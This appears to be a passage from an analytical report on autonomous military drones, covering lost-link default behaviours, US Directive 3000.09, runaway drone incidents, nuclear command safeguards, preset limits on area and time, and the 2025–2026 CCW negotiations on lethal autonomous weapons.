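By contrast, Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report from June, writes that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand until they were close to the target, and that full autonomy was perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. An army has good reasons to agree. Both sides in Ukraine use many of the same vehicles, so a drone that attacks whatever looks like a tank near the front may destroy a friendly one. A drone that flies without a link also sends back no pictures, so its commander may never learn what it hit.

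Those reasons are strongest near the front and weaken with distance. Three hundred kilometres behind enemy lines there are no friendly tanks, the link is most fragile, and the only people at risk from a mistake are the enemy's civilians. The reasons are also weak in air defence, where the target is usually another drone. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95 per cent of an interception, with the operator only picking the target. So full autonomy will probably spread first among long-range attack drones and interceptors, while people keep choosing targets for short-range drones for longer.

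The forecast could easily be wrong, because each side reacts to the other. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. Better radios or cheaper fibre would reduce the pressure to move decisions on board, and better jammers would increase it. To find out which is happening, a legislator would learn more by asking in what share of last month's attacks a person had marked the target than by reading policy statements.

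## What the machine does when contact is lost

Every unmanned force loses contact with some of its machines through jamming, hills, broken cables or ordinary faults. A machine that loses contact follows its lost-link behaviour, a setting that someone chose before launch. The setting is in effect a standing order from the controller, which the machine follows while nobody can correct it.

A default is fail-safe if loss of contact stops the use of force. It is fail-deadly if loss of contact lets the use of force continue or sets it off. Enemies can often cut contact on purpose, so either default gives them some control over the machine's use of force.

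| Default | What the machine does | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Comes down where it is or at a preset site | The attack stops, and the enemy may capture the machine intact |
| Return | Flies back to a preset point | The attack stops, and the flight home may reveal the base |
| Circle and wait | Stays in the area until contact returns or fuel runs low | Time to shoot the machine down or move the target |
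| Self-destruct | Destroys itself | A jammer destroys drones as well as a gun would, though it leaves little to study |
| Finish an attack already ordered | Continues towards a target that a person chose | Little, except that nobody can abort if the target turns out to be wrong |
| Seek new targets | Searches and attacks by itself | The enemy can't prevent an attack but can influence where it falls, for example with decoys |
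| Attack because contact was lost | Treats silence as the order to attack | Anyone who can cut the link can start the attack |

Landing, returning, waiting and self-destruction are fail-safe, and the other defaults are fail-deadly. "Fail-safe" refers only to the use of force. A large drone that comes down on a motorway can still kill people, and people in a convoy may die if a drone stops protecting it.

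Many routines combine several defaults. A drone might climb to regain the signal, circle for five minutes, fly home, and destroy itself if it can't get there. A reviewer should ask for the whole sequence and how long contact must be lost before it starts. If the sequence starts after ten seconds, gaps like those on Ukraine's Starshield connections in October 2026 would make a force abandon its missions. A drone that waits half an hour may spend that time carrying out an order its controller has already cancelled.

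### When it pays to continue

Suppose a drone loses contact on its way to attack. Let B be the controller's gain from hitting the right target, H the harm from hitting a wrong one, and q the probability that the target is right. On average, continuing brings qB and costs (1 − q)H. If stopping brings nothing and costs nothing, continuing pays only if

qB > (1 − q)H, which is the same as q > H / (B + H).

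If a wrong attack does as much harm as a right one does good, q must exceed 0.5. If the harm is nine times the good, q must exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times the good, q must exceed 0.99.

Stopping can also cause a loss, for instance if the enemy captures the drone. If that loss is C, the threshold falls to (H − C) / (B + H). With H at nine times B and C equal to B, q must exceed 0.8. A controller with expensive or secret drones therefore has more reason to let them continue, even though the people at risk from a mistake are no safer.

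The probability q that the target is right also falls the longer contact is lost. Suppose q is 0.98 at the last contact, and each minute brings a 1 per cent chance of a change that the drone can't detect, such as a cancelled order or a bus that parks beside the target. The probability barely changes during an 18-second dive, but it drops below 0.9 after about eight and a half minutes and to 0.54 after an hour. The same cautious controller could therefore let a drone finish a dive but not hunt for an hour.

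An analyst who has no access to the controller's reasoning can treat the default as some evidence of how much the controller cares about mistakes, provided that the controller knew the error rate. In the earlier example of software looking for 5 missile launchers among 1,000 trucks, q was about 0.31. A controller who knows this and still lets drones attack there without a link must judge the harm of hitting a truck to be less than 0.45 times the gain from hitting a launcher.

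### When the enemy chooses the moment

The relevant q is the probability that a drone has the right target, given that it has lost contact. If faults cut links at random, the drones that lose contact are much like the rest, but an enemy with a jammer doesn't choose links at random, so the drones it cuts off may be different.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 95 at right targets and 5 at wrong ones, such as decoys beside a clinic. While the links work, operators notice the 5 mistakes and abort those attacks. Assume again that H is nine times B. If random faults cut 10 per cent of the links, then on average 9.5 of the drones that lose contact have right targets and 0.5 have wrong ones. For these drones q is 0.95, so continuing is better than aborting.

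Suppose the enemy knows that the drones continue after losing contact. Jamming the drones heading for its real launchers won't save the launchers. But if it wants the army to hit the clinic, it can jam the 5 drones heading there so that nobody can abort their attack. Including the random faults, 9.5 drones with right targets and 5 with wrong ones have now lost contact. Among these drones, q is 0.66, well below the threshold.

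If the enemy knows that the drones stop when they lose contact, it will instead jam the ones heading for its launchers, and the army loses B each time the jamming succeeds. The table compares the army's losses under the two defaults, excluding random faults.

| Flights the enemy can jam | Loss if drones stop | Loss if drones continue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5B | 45B |
| 20 | 20B | 45B |
| 45 | 45B | 45B |
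| 60 | 60B | 45B |

Stopping is better unless the enemy can jam more than 45 flights. The numbers are invented, and a real enemy often can't tell where a drone is heading until it is close. But the example shows why heavy jamming can push even a careful controller towards a fail-deadly default.

A controller can avoid part of this choice by letting a drone continue after losing contact only if a person has already confirmed its target. Jamming then stops any drone whose target is unconfirmed and no longer saves a confirmed target, so it gives the enemy little power to cause wrong attacks. The drone could still attack wrongly if the person made a mistake or the situation changes during the final approach.

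### The American rule on lost communications

The United States once had an explicit rule for lost contact. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under that version, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could attack only individual targets or specific groups that an authorised human operator had already selected. A drone could therefore finish its dive at a tank the operator had marked, but it couldn't look for another tank to attack.

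When the Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023, it left that sentence out. The current text has no separate rule for what a weapon must do when communications fail.

Part of the old rule survives indirectly. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from a special senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this wording new in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and explains that any autonomous mode now triggers the review. A drone that starts to choose its own targets when the link fails has such a mode. Unless another exemption covers it, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding.

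The change may be smaller in practice than it looks, because the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its ordinary rules. The main loss is clarity. An engineer could check whether a drone met the 2012 wording by switching off the radio and watching what it did, but the 2023 wording depends on how people intend to use the weapon, which is harder to test.

The 2023 directive sets a different condition for fully autonomous weapons, which must complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it has to stop. But this duty applies only when the drone can't keep within its limits, so a drone that loses contact while still inside its area, with time left, may apparently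 keep attacking.

The rule for operator-supervised weapons is less clear. By definition, their operators can step in even if the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. A strict reader could therefore conclude that such a weapon must stop by itself when its link fails, though a designer could answer that this requirement isn't in the text.

Loss of contact matters more since 2023 because the supervisors can be further away. The earlier directive exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they protected a crewed base or vehicle. According to Scharre, the old wording required people to be in the same place as the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The exemptions cover only weapons used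 against equipment, such as incoming missiles and aircraft, not against people. If the network fails, there may be nobody near enough to switch the weapon off.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found other weaknesses in the new text:

- The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.
- Testing now has to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, where the old text said "ensure".
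- The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, police or border forces.

Human Rights Watch also objects that officials deleted a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. That criticism is weaker, because the next paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires designers to guard against unauthorised interference. Another gap is that the directive exempts munitions an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, which probably include many fibre-optic attack drones.

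It is unclear how often the senior review has constrained anything. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. A legislative measure summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Legislators would then learn of the exceptions, but not what each drone does when its link fails.

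### Changes ordered and proposed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would prevent a hasty rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and their allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September. Anyone assessing an American weapon therefore needs to know which version of the directive officials applied when they approved it.

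The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be both robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A drone can be both while its link works. When the link fails, a drone that keeps attacking is robust but no longer controllable, while one that stops gives up performance because nobody can correct it. The memorandum doesn't rank the two goals, so whoever writes the new directive or programs the drone has to decide which takes priority.

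The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, monitoring data for their controllers, and "fail-safe mechanisms" that enable manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons select targets and a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

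Those records would be very useful for judging lost-link behaviour because they would show how a default had worked in practice. But a manual control mechanism doesn't help when the controls can't reach the machine. A legislator who wants a fail-safe default would have to ask for it directly, for example by reviving the 2012 sentence and extending it to autonomous weapons. Enforcing it would also take money. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, as the Arms Control Association reports.

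### Runaway drones

A fail-safe default works only if the machine carries it out. On 13 September 2009, a crew lost control of an armed American MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and the drone kept flying towards the northern border with Tajikistan. An American F-15E fighter shot it down before it left Afghan airspace. By later accounts, the missile destroyed the engine, and the drone's crew then regained contact in time to steer the falling aircraft into a mountainside.

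On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed helicopter drone, during a test flight in southern Maryland. The drone's software should have sent it back to base. Instead it flew about 37 km towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. After roughly half an hour, operators regained contact through another ground station and brought it home. The Navy blamed a software fault.

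On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, an experimental stealth drone about as large as a fighter, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Videos show the two aircraft close together before the missile hits. Most likely, the Russians had lost control of the drone and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, but Russia has not publicly explained what happened. If so, the shootdown only partly worked, because the wreck fell on Ukrainian-held ground and Ukrainian specialists collected the pieces.

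In all three cases, someone had a second way to reach the machine, either a fighter nearby or another ground station. That was possible because each case involved only one large drone. No air force could send a fighter after each of 500 small drones with the same software fault, so a large force depends much more on its defaults working the first time.

Jamming and spoofing can also send drones into countries that have no part in the war. In late August 2025, a drone crashed in a field in Estonia's Tartu County, but nobody was hurt. Estonian security officials concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian drone meant for a target in Russia, and that Russian interference with satellite navigation had pushed it off course. In the autumn of 2024, independent monitors counted dozens of Russian Shahed drones entering Belarus, a Russian ally, while Ukrainian units were feeding such drones false satellite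 positions. Belarusian forces shot some of them down.

These drones had lost navigation rather than contact with their operators, but losing navigation can also defeat the defaults meant for lost contact. A drone can't return home if it doesn't know where it is, and one with a false position may fly to another country while trying to return. A reviewer should therefore ask what a drone does when it loses the link and satellite navigation together, since a capable enemy will usually jam both.

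Governments can also use jamming as an excuse. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, Belarus suggested that electronic warfare had led them astray. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. The Polish government considered the incursion deliberate, and the number of drones supports that view but doesn't prove it. A drone's navigation logs could help settle such disputes if investigators recovered them intact.

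Sometimes it is unclear even who owned the drone. On 10 March 2022, a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Russia and Ukraine each denied having launched it, and nobody has publicly established why it flew there.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear states' arrangements for a loss of contact range from a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until contact is restored to a system that could pass on launch orders after the leadership had died.

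A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't arm without the right code, so neither a thief nor a crew acting without permission can use it. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, where allied troops guarded many of them. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

The lock is fail-safe because the weapon stays unusable if no code arrives. This puts "never" ahead of "always" in the always/never dilemma. For this reason, the American navy long kept such locks off its missile submarines, which might lose contact in a war. It did not make their crews depend on a code from outside until the late 1990s.

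A similar lock on a drone's warhead would let the drone fly but not attack until it received a code. If the navigation software failed as the Fire Scout's did, a drone without the code could still crash into something, but its warhead would not explode. An operator could send the code before the drone entered the jammed area, but from then on the lock would no longer prevent a wrong attack.

### Letters of last resort

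Britain relies on people instead. Its missile submarines can launch without a code from London. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the four submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the decision to the commander. So the letter can be fail-safe or fail-deadly, and an enemy can't find out which. In the example of the jammed drones, the enemy gained most by knowing the default. Secrecy works for Britain partly because nobody has ever had to act on a letter. But a drone force loses contact every day, and an observant enemy would soon work out what its machines do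 when that happens.

A submarine commander also can't treat one missed message as proof that the government is gone. The crew must make a series of checks, including, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The threshold formula explains this caution. If a mistaken launch would do 999 times as much harm as a justified one would do good, q must exceed 0.999, and silence has too many innocent causes to provide that much certainty.

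### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leadership. The system went on duty in 1985, after a test in November 1984 in which a command rocket transmitted a launch order to an intercontinental missile.

By the best-known account of Perimeter, the Soviet leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure. The system would also check whether communications with the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit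 launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In this account, an enemy could not have set off a launch just by jamming Soviet communications. Besides loss of contact, the system required a prior decision by the leadership, signs of nuclear explosions and action by the officers. Its defenders said it made a mistaken war less likely, since a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait.

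Much depends on whether the officers were really in the bunker. The main witness is Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system and described the bunker crew to the American researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. Hoffman concluded in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told American interviewers in 1993 that he and his colleagues had designed an automatic system, but the military leadership turned it down.

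Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave a different account in 1992. He described a system that would launch the missiles automatically when its sensors detected an attack, even if all the leaders were dead. He may have been describing the rejected design or simplifying a system in which a human took the last step, or he may have been right.

Yarynich's account is more detailed, and Surikov's supports it on the main point, so it is more likely than not that people remained in the system of 1985. But all this evidence comes from interviews, because the technical documents are secret, and it is even weaker evidence about the present system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not shown outsiders how it now works.

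If Yarynich was right, the last safeguard was a few officers who could look at the evidence and decline to launch. A drone that has lost its link has no such crew on board, so the controller has to include any reasons for holding back in its instructions before it takes off.

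## Limits on place, time and target set before launch

Those instructions usually include preset limits on where, for how long and how many times a machine may attack, and on what types of target. Because people fix these limits before launch, jamming can't stop the machine from receiving them. But the machine has to apply them by itself, and each limit depends on something on board that can go wrong.

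| Limit | What the machine needs | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A position it can trust | The software places the drone inside the boundary when it is outside |
| Duration | A clock, or a limited supply of fuel | The clock restarts, or the drone lands and waits |
| Type of target | Reliable recognition | The software mistakes a truck for a launcher, or a decoy misleads it |
| Number of attacks | A count shared across the force | Drones that have lost touch with one another keep separate counts |

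### What enforces each limit

A planner enforces a limit on area by loading the corner points of a boundary into the drone. In flight, the software keeps comparing the drone's position with the boundary and blocks the weapon outside it. Spoofing defeats this check, and ordinary navigation errors can too. If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 500 metres, it must stop attacking 500 metres short of every edge to be sure of staying inside the boundary. In a square of 5 by 5 km, that leaves 4 by 4 km, or 64 per cent of the area, so a controller who badly wants to find targets will be tempted to leave out the margin.

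A reviewer should also ask whether the limit applies to the target's position as well as the drone's. If the software checks only the drone's position, a drone just inside the boundary could attack a vehicle a kilometre outside it.

A time limit is easier to enforce because a clock needs no outside signal. But a drone that sets its clock by satellite can receive a false time, and a computer that restarts after a power failure may begin counting again from zero. Fuel is a cruder limit but harder to defeat, since a drone with two hours of fuel can't attack four hours after launch. That limit fails if the drone can land and wait. The fibre-optic drones that wait beside roads use little power until a vehicle passes, and an autonomous version would be much like a mine that can chase its target.

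A limit on the type of target depends on recognition software, which makes more mistakes as it scans more civilian objects. Even correct recognition may not be enough, because a correctly identified tank could be on display outside a war museum or have a crew that is trying to surrender.

A single drone that destroys itself when it attacks can attack only once, but capping the number of attacks by a whole force is much harder. Suppose a commander launches 50 such drones and wants no more than 10 attacks. If the drones share a count by radio, jamming can break up their network. If they split into five groups of ten before the first attack, and each group keeps its own count, all 50 could attack without any group exceeding 10. The commander can prevent this by allotting the attacks before launch, for example by arming only 10 of the drones. The cap then holds without radio contact, but some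 armed drones may never find a target while unarmed ones fly past several.

A fault in the main software could disable all these checks at once. The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington in 2010 was programmed to return to base but did not. A separate circuit that cuts power to the warhead when a timer runs out could still work after such a fault. Limits on fuel and the number of warheads are more dependable still, because no software fault can add more of either in flight.

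### How many wrong attacks to expect

Limits on area and time reduce the number of civilians a machine comes across. If the machine attacks everything it takes for a target, the expected number of wrong attacks is

civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area × time × false-recognition rate

Suppose 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre enter the search area each hour. That makes 4 × 25 × 2 = 200 vehicles over 25 square kilometres and 2 hours. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for military targets, the controller should expect 2 mistaken attacks. Halving both the area and the time leaves 50 vehicles and an expected 0.5 mistaken attacks.

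The number of wrong attacks will vary around the average of 2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent under the wider limits and 39 per cent under the tighter ones.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Traffic is equally heavy everywhere and throughout the mission.
- The force sees every vehicle. If it saw only a fifth of them, it would expect 0.4 wrong attacks under the wider limits.
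- The force has enough drones to attack everything it misidentifies. A lone single-use drone can't make 2 wrong attacks.
- The software judges each vehicle once. If it judged each one ten times, with independent errors, and attacked after any positive result, about 9.6 per cent of the vehicles would trigger an attack, and the expected number would rise to 19.
- The error rate from testing holds in war. If the real rate is 3 per cent, 2 wrong attacks become 6.

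The controller chooses the area and the time but can only estimate the software's error rate, and that estimate is less reliable against an enemy who uses decoys. This is a good reason to rely on tight limits even when the software has done well in tests.

If missile launchers also turn up evenly across the area and over time, halving both limits cuts the number of correct attacks to a quarter as well, so the share of attacks that go wrong stays the same. To improve that share, the controller has to choose a better place or hour. If a night curfew cuts traffic from 4 vehicles to 1, the expected number of wrong attacks also falls to 0.5, but the force can still search the full 25 square kilometres for the full 2 hours.

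Limits on each mission don't cap the force's total number of wrong attacks either. A hundred missions under the tighter limits would still produce about 50.

### Mines that expire and drones that hunt radars

The mine is the oldest weapon that attacks without live orders. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how long anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for instance by artillery or aircraft, may stay dangerous. At least 90 per cent of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

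If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the standard allows up to 1,000 to remain after a month and up to 10 to still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets the standard, the backup may fail in at most 1 per cent of the remaining mines. The combined failure rate can be this low because the two mechanisms can fail independently. The backup needs no signal because a flat battery disarms the mine.

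The percentages are requirements for design and construction, so they don't guarantee how mines will perform in mud or frost. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages. A time limit also doesn't protect anyone who steps on a mine before the limit expires. Still, the mine rule is specific enough for an inspector to test, while most proposals for autonomous weapons are much vaguer. A comparable rule for drones might require that no more than one in 1,000 could still attack ten minutes after its time limit.

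A closer precedent for today's drones is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel developed in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals that match a stored list. When it detects a match, it dives at the source without further human approval. The original version could search for about two and a half hours. An ordinary radar-seeking missile flies for only minutes, so the person who fires it usually has good reason to think a radar is there, whereas a Harpy crew may know only that there could be one in the area.

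The Harpy targets only radars, which are unusually easy to recognise by their transmissions while they are operating. But a sensor that detects only radio signals can't distinguish a radar in a field from one on a hospital roof. An enemy can also switch its radars off or set up a decoy transmitter. The limit on target type therefore mostly ensures that the weapon dives at the right kind of transmitter, while the safety of people nearby depends on where and when the crew launches it.

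Most older autonomous weapons stayed much closer to their users. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes systems that shot down incoming munitions while their operators stood close enough to notice a change in the situation and switch the weapon off. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, newer weapons can operate over larger areas and for longer, and may attack more complex types of target. Preset limits matter more for these weapons and are also harder to set well.

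### The Geneva text of December 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 12 years. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group worked by consensus, so any state could block a text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a working draft that includes all the limits described above. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

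- They should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- They should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- They should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
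- They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The wording leaves states a good deal of freedom. The draft introduces the measures with "should", whereas its prohibitions are absolute. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer could meet the third measure even if nobody could recall the weapon. The draft also sets no numerical limits, so a state could describe an area of 10,000 square kilometres as a restriction.

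A separate paragraph would prohibit using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack human judgement and control. It also asked the group to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for it. Preset limits depend on this predictability, because a commander has to predict what a drone will attack inside an area to know how small to make the area.

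Even so, the December draft went further than an earlier report by the group. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that the earlier report let states decide whether they needed any limits on targets, duration, area or scale.

### What survived in September 2026

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The draft of 1 September still contained most of the measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Paragraph 36 of the draft covered scale, type of target, time, space and number of attacks, along with human control over changes to the mission and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

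Two days later, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revised draft. According to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall". Austria regretted the removal, noting that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. The December draft would have barred states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

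The group adopted its final report by consensus. All 128 countries agreed to it, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The evidence about individual limits is uneven:

| Measure in the December draft | Fate in September |
|---|---|
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | In the draft of 1 September; probably kept, perhaps in weaker words |
| No significant change of mission by the weapon itself | Still in the text on the evening of adoption |
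| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Deactivation was in the draft of 1 September; its final form is less certain |
| Ban on making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Removed on 3 September |

The best evidence for the rule on mission changes is a United Nations transcript of a statement Turkey made shortly before the group adopted the report. Turkey said that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. It would have had little reason to say this if the rule had been removed.

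The same statement suggests that the other limits were kept. In December, the rule on mission changes was third in the list, after the chain of command and the limits on targets, time, area and number. By 4 September it was fourth. The chair had split one of the items in two and said he was keeping both parts, which would explain the shift if the limits were still there. This is an inference from the numbering, and it doesn't show how strong the final wording is.

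There are reasons to expect weaker wording. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair told that meeting that the adopted report requires control and human judgement and specifies measures to achieve them, but he did not list the measures. Any particular limit can be checked in paragraph 36 of the report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, before relying on it.

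The report's description of an autonomous weapon also matters, because a state could otherwise escape the rules by calling its preset limits human control. The chair said in the United Nations transcript that a weapon that picks its own targets from a category is still autonomous, even though a person chose the category. He contrasted such a category with a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. A drone ordered to attack any missile launcher in a given valley therefore fits the description.

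### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to a conference of the treaty's members, which had to decide what to do with it. The members held widely different positions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed banning those that are unpredictable and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target and on duration, area and scale, and restrictions on use where civilians are present. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) notes that the Red Cross also demands effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. The Red Cross therefore wants preset limits in addition to live oversight.

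In September 2025 Brazil told the experts on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and wanted the conference to open negotiations on a protocol.

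The United States has long preferred non-binding guidance to a new treaty. In September its delegation told the experts that the chair's draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation, but it wanted more work on how the text stated existing law. It pointed out that countries have different obligations because they belong to different treaties.

Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting, it said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

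The Russian argument has some force for a well-tested weapon in a small area, where software may do better than a frightened soldier. But if each state chooses its own methods, other states have no agreed limits to check. If a state promised to keep a drone within 25 square kilometres for two hours, investigators could at least compare that promise with the drone's flight record.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference ended. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which meant delegates had not agreed on them. At about 2 am on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases,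 and by 3.30 am both had been removed.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left open what the instrument would contain and whether it would bind anyone. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States and argues that either can now veto binding rules. The consensus rule does allow this, though it gives every other member the same power. For now, the limits in the Geneva texts create no new obligations. States remain bound by the existing law of armed conflict, treaties they have joined and their own policies, such as the American directive's condition on time and area.

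### Control or a ceiling on the damage

Preset limits give a controller real influence over what a force does, but how much depends on what the controller knows. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack launchers on an isolated military base during the next 20 minutes, and scouts have just photographed the base and seen no civilians. The commander can predict fairly well what the drone will attack, and has in effect made most of the decision. If the drone instead searches 25 square kilometres of farmland for two hours, the limits still cap the damage, and the commander can predict roughly how many mistakes the drone will make. But the drone's software selects which vehicles to hit, and the commander can't predict which ones it will select.

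Turkey took a position close to the American one that people can exercise judgement through automation. It told the experts that references to control and human judgement should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. That is reasonable, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or so at a spot the crew chose, so the comparison gets weaker the longer an autonomous weapon operates and the larger the area it covers.

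Devitt proposes a more demanding way to decide in advance, an "advance control directive". It would record what a commander authorises an autonomous weapon to do later, when events move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. It resembles the advance care directives used in hospitals, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would prepare the directive by working with the weapon in development, exercises and simulations. For a weapon that reacts in milliseconds, the simulation would slow events down so that people could examine each decision. For an underwater drone on patrol for weeks, it would speed events up and skip the periods when nothing happens. The people who signed the directive would be accountable for what followed. After an incident, investigators could compare the directive with what the weapon did.

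The directive would improve on limits of place and time alone because it would force someone to think through difficult cases, such as a bus that stops beside a launcher. It would also make it harder to blame the software afterwards. But when something unexpected happens, a drone without a link can only follow its program, with no equivalent of the doctor or relative who interprets a patient's directive. Devitt accepts that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough. A directive can therefore make a commander responsible for an attack they did not foresee.

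### Who can change the limits

How firmly a limit binds a weapon depends on how the limit can be changed. The Geneva rule on mission parameters deals with changes made by the weapon itself, but the December draft covered only significant ones, which left room for gradual change. If a 5 per cent extension of the search area does not count as significant, the software could make ten in a row and expand 25 square kilometres to about 41. A firmer rule would measure the total change from the limits a person last approved.

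People can also loosen limits. An operator may widen the area because the drones are finding nothing. A commander may add a type of target to the list, or the manufacturer may change the recognition threshold in an update. Each change would satisfy the Geneva rule because it is a human intervention. Whether it serves the controller depends on whether the person had the authority to make it.

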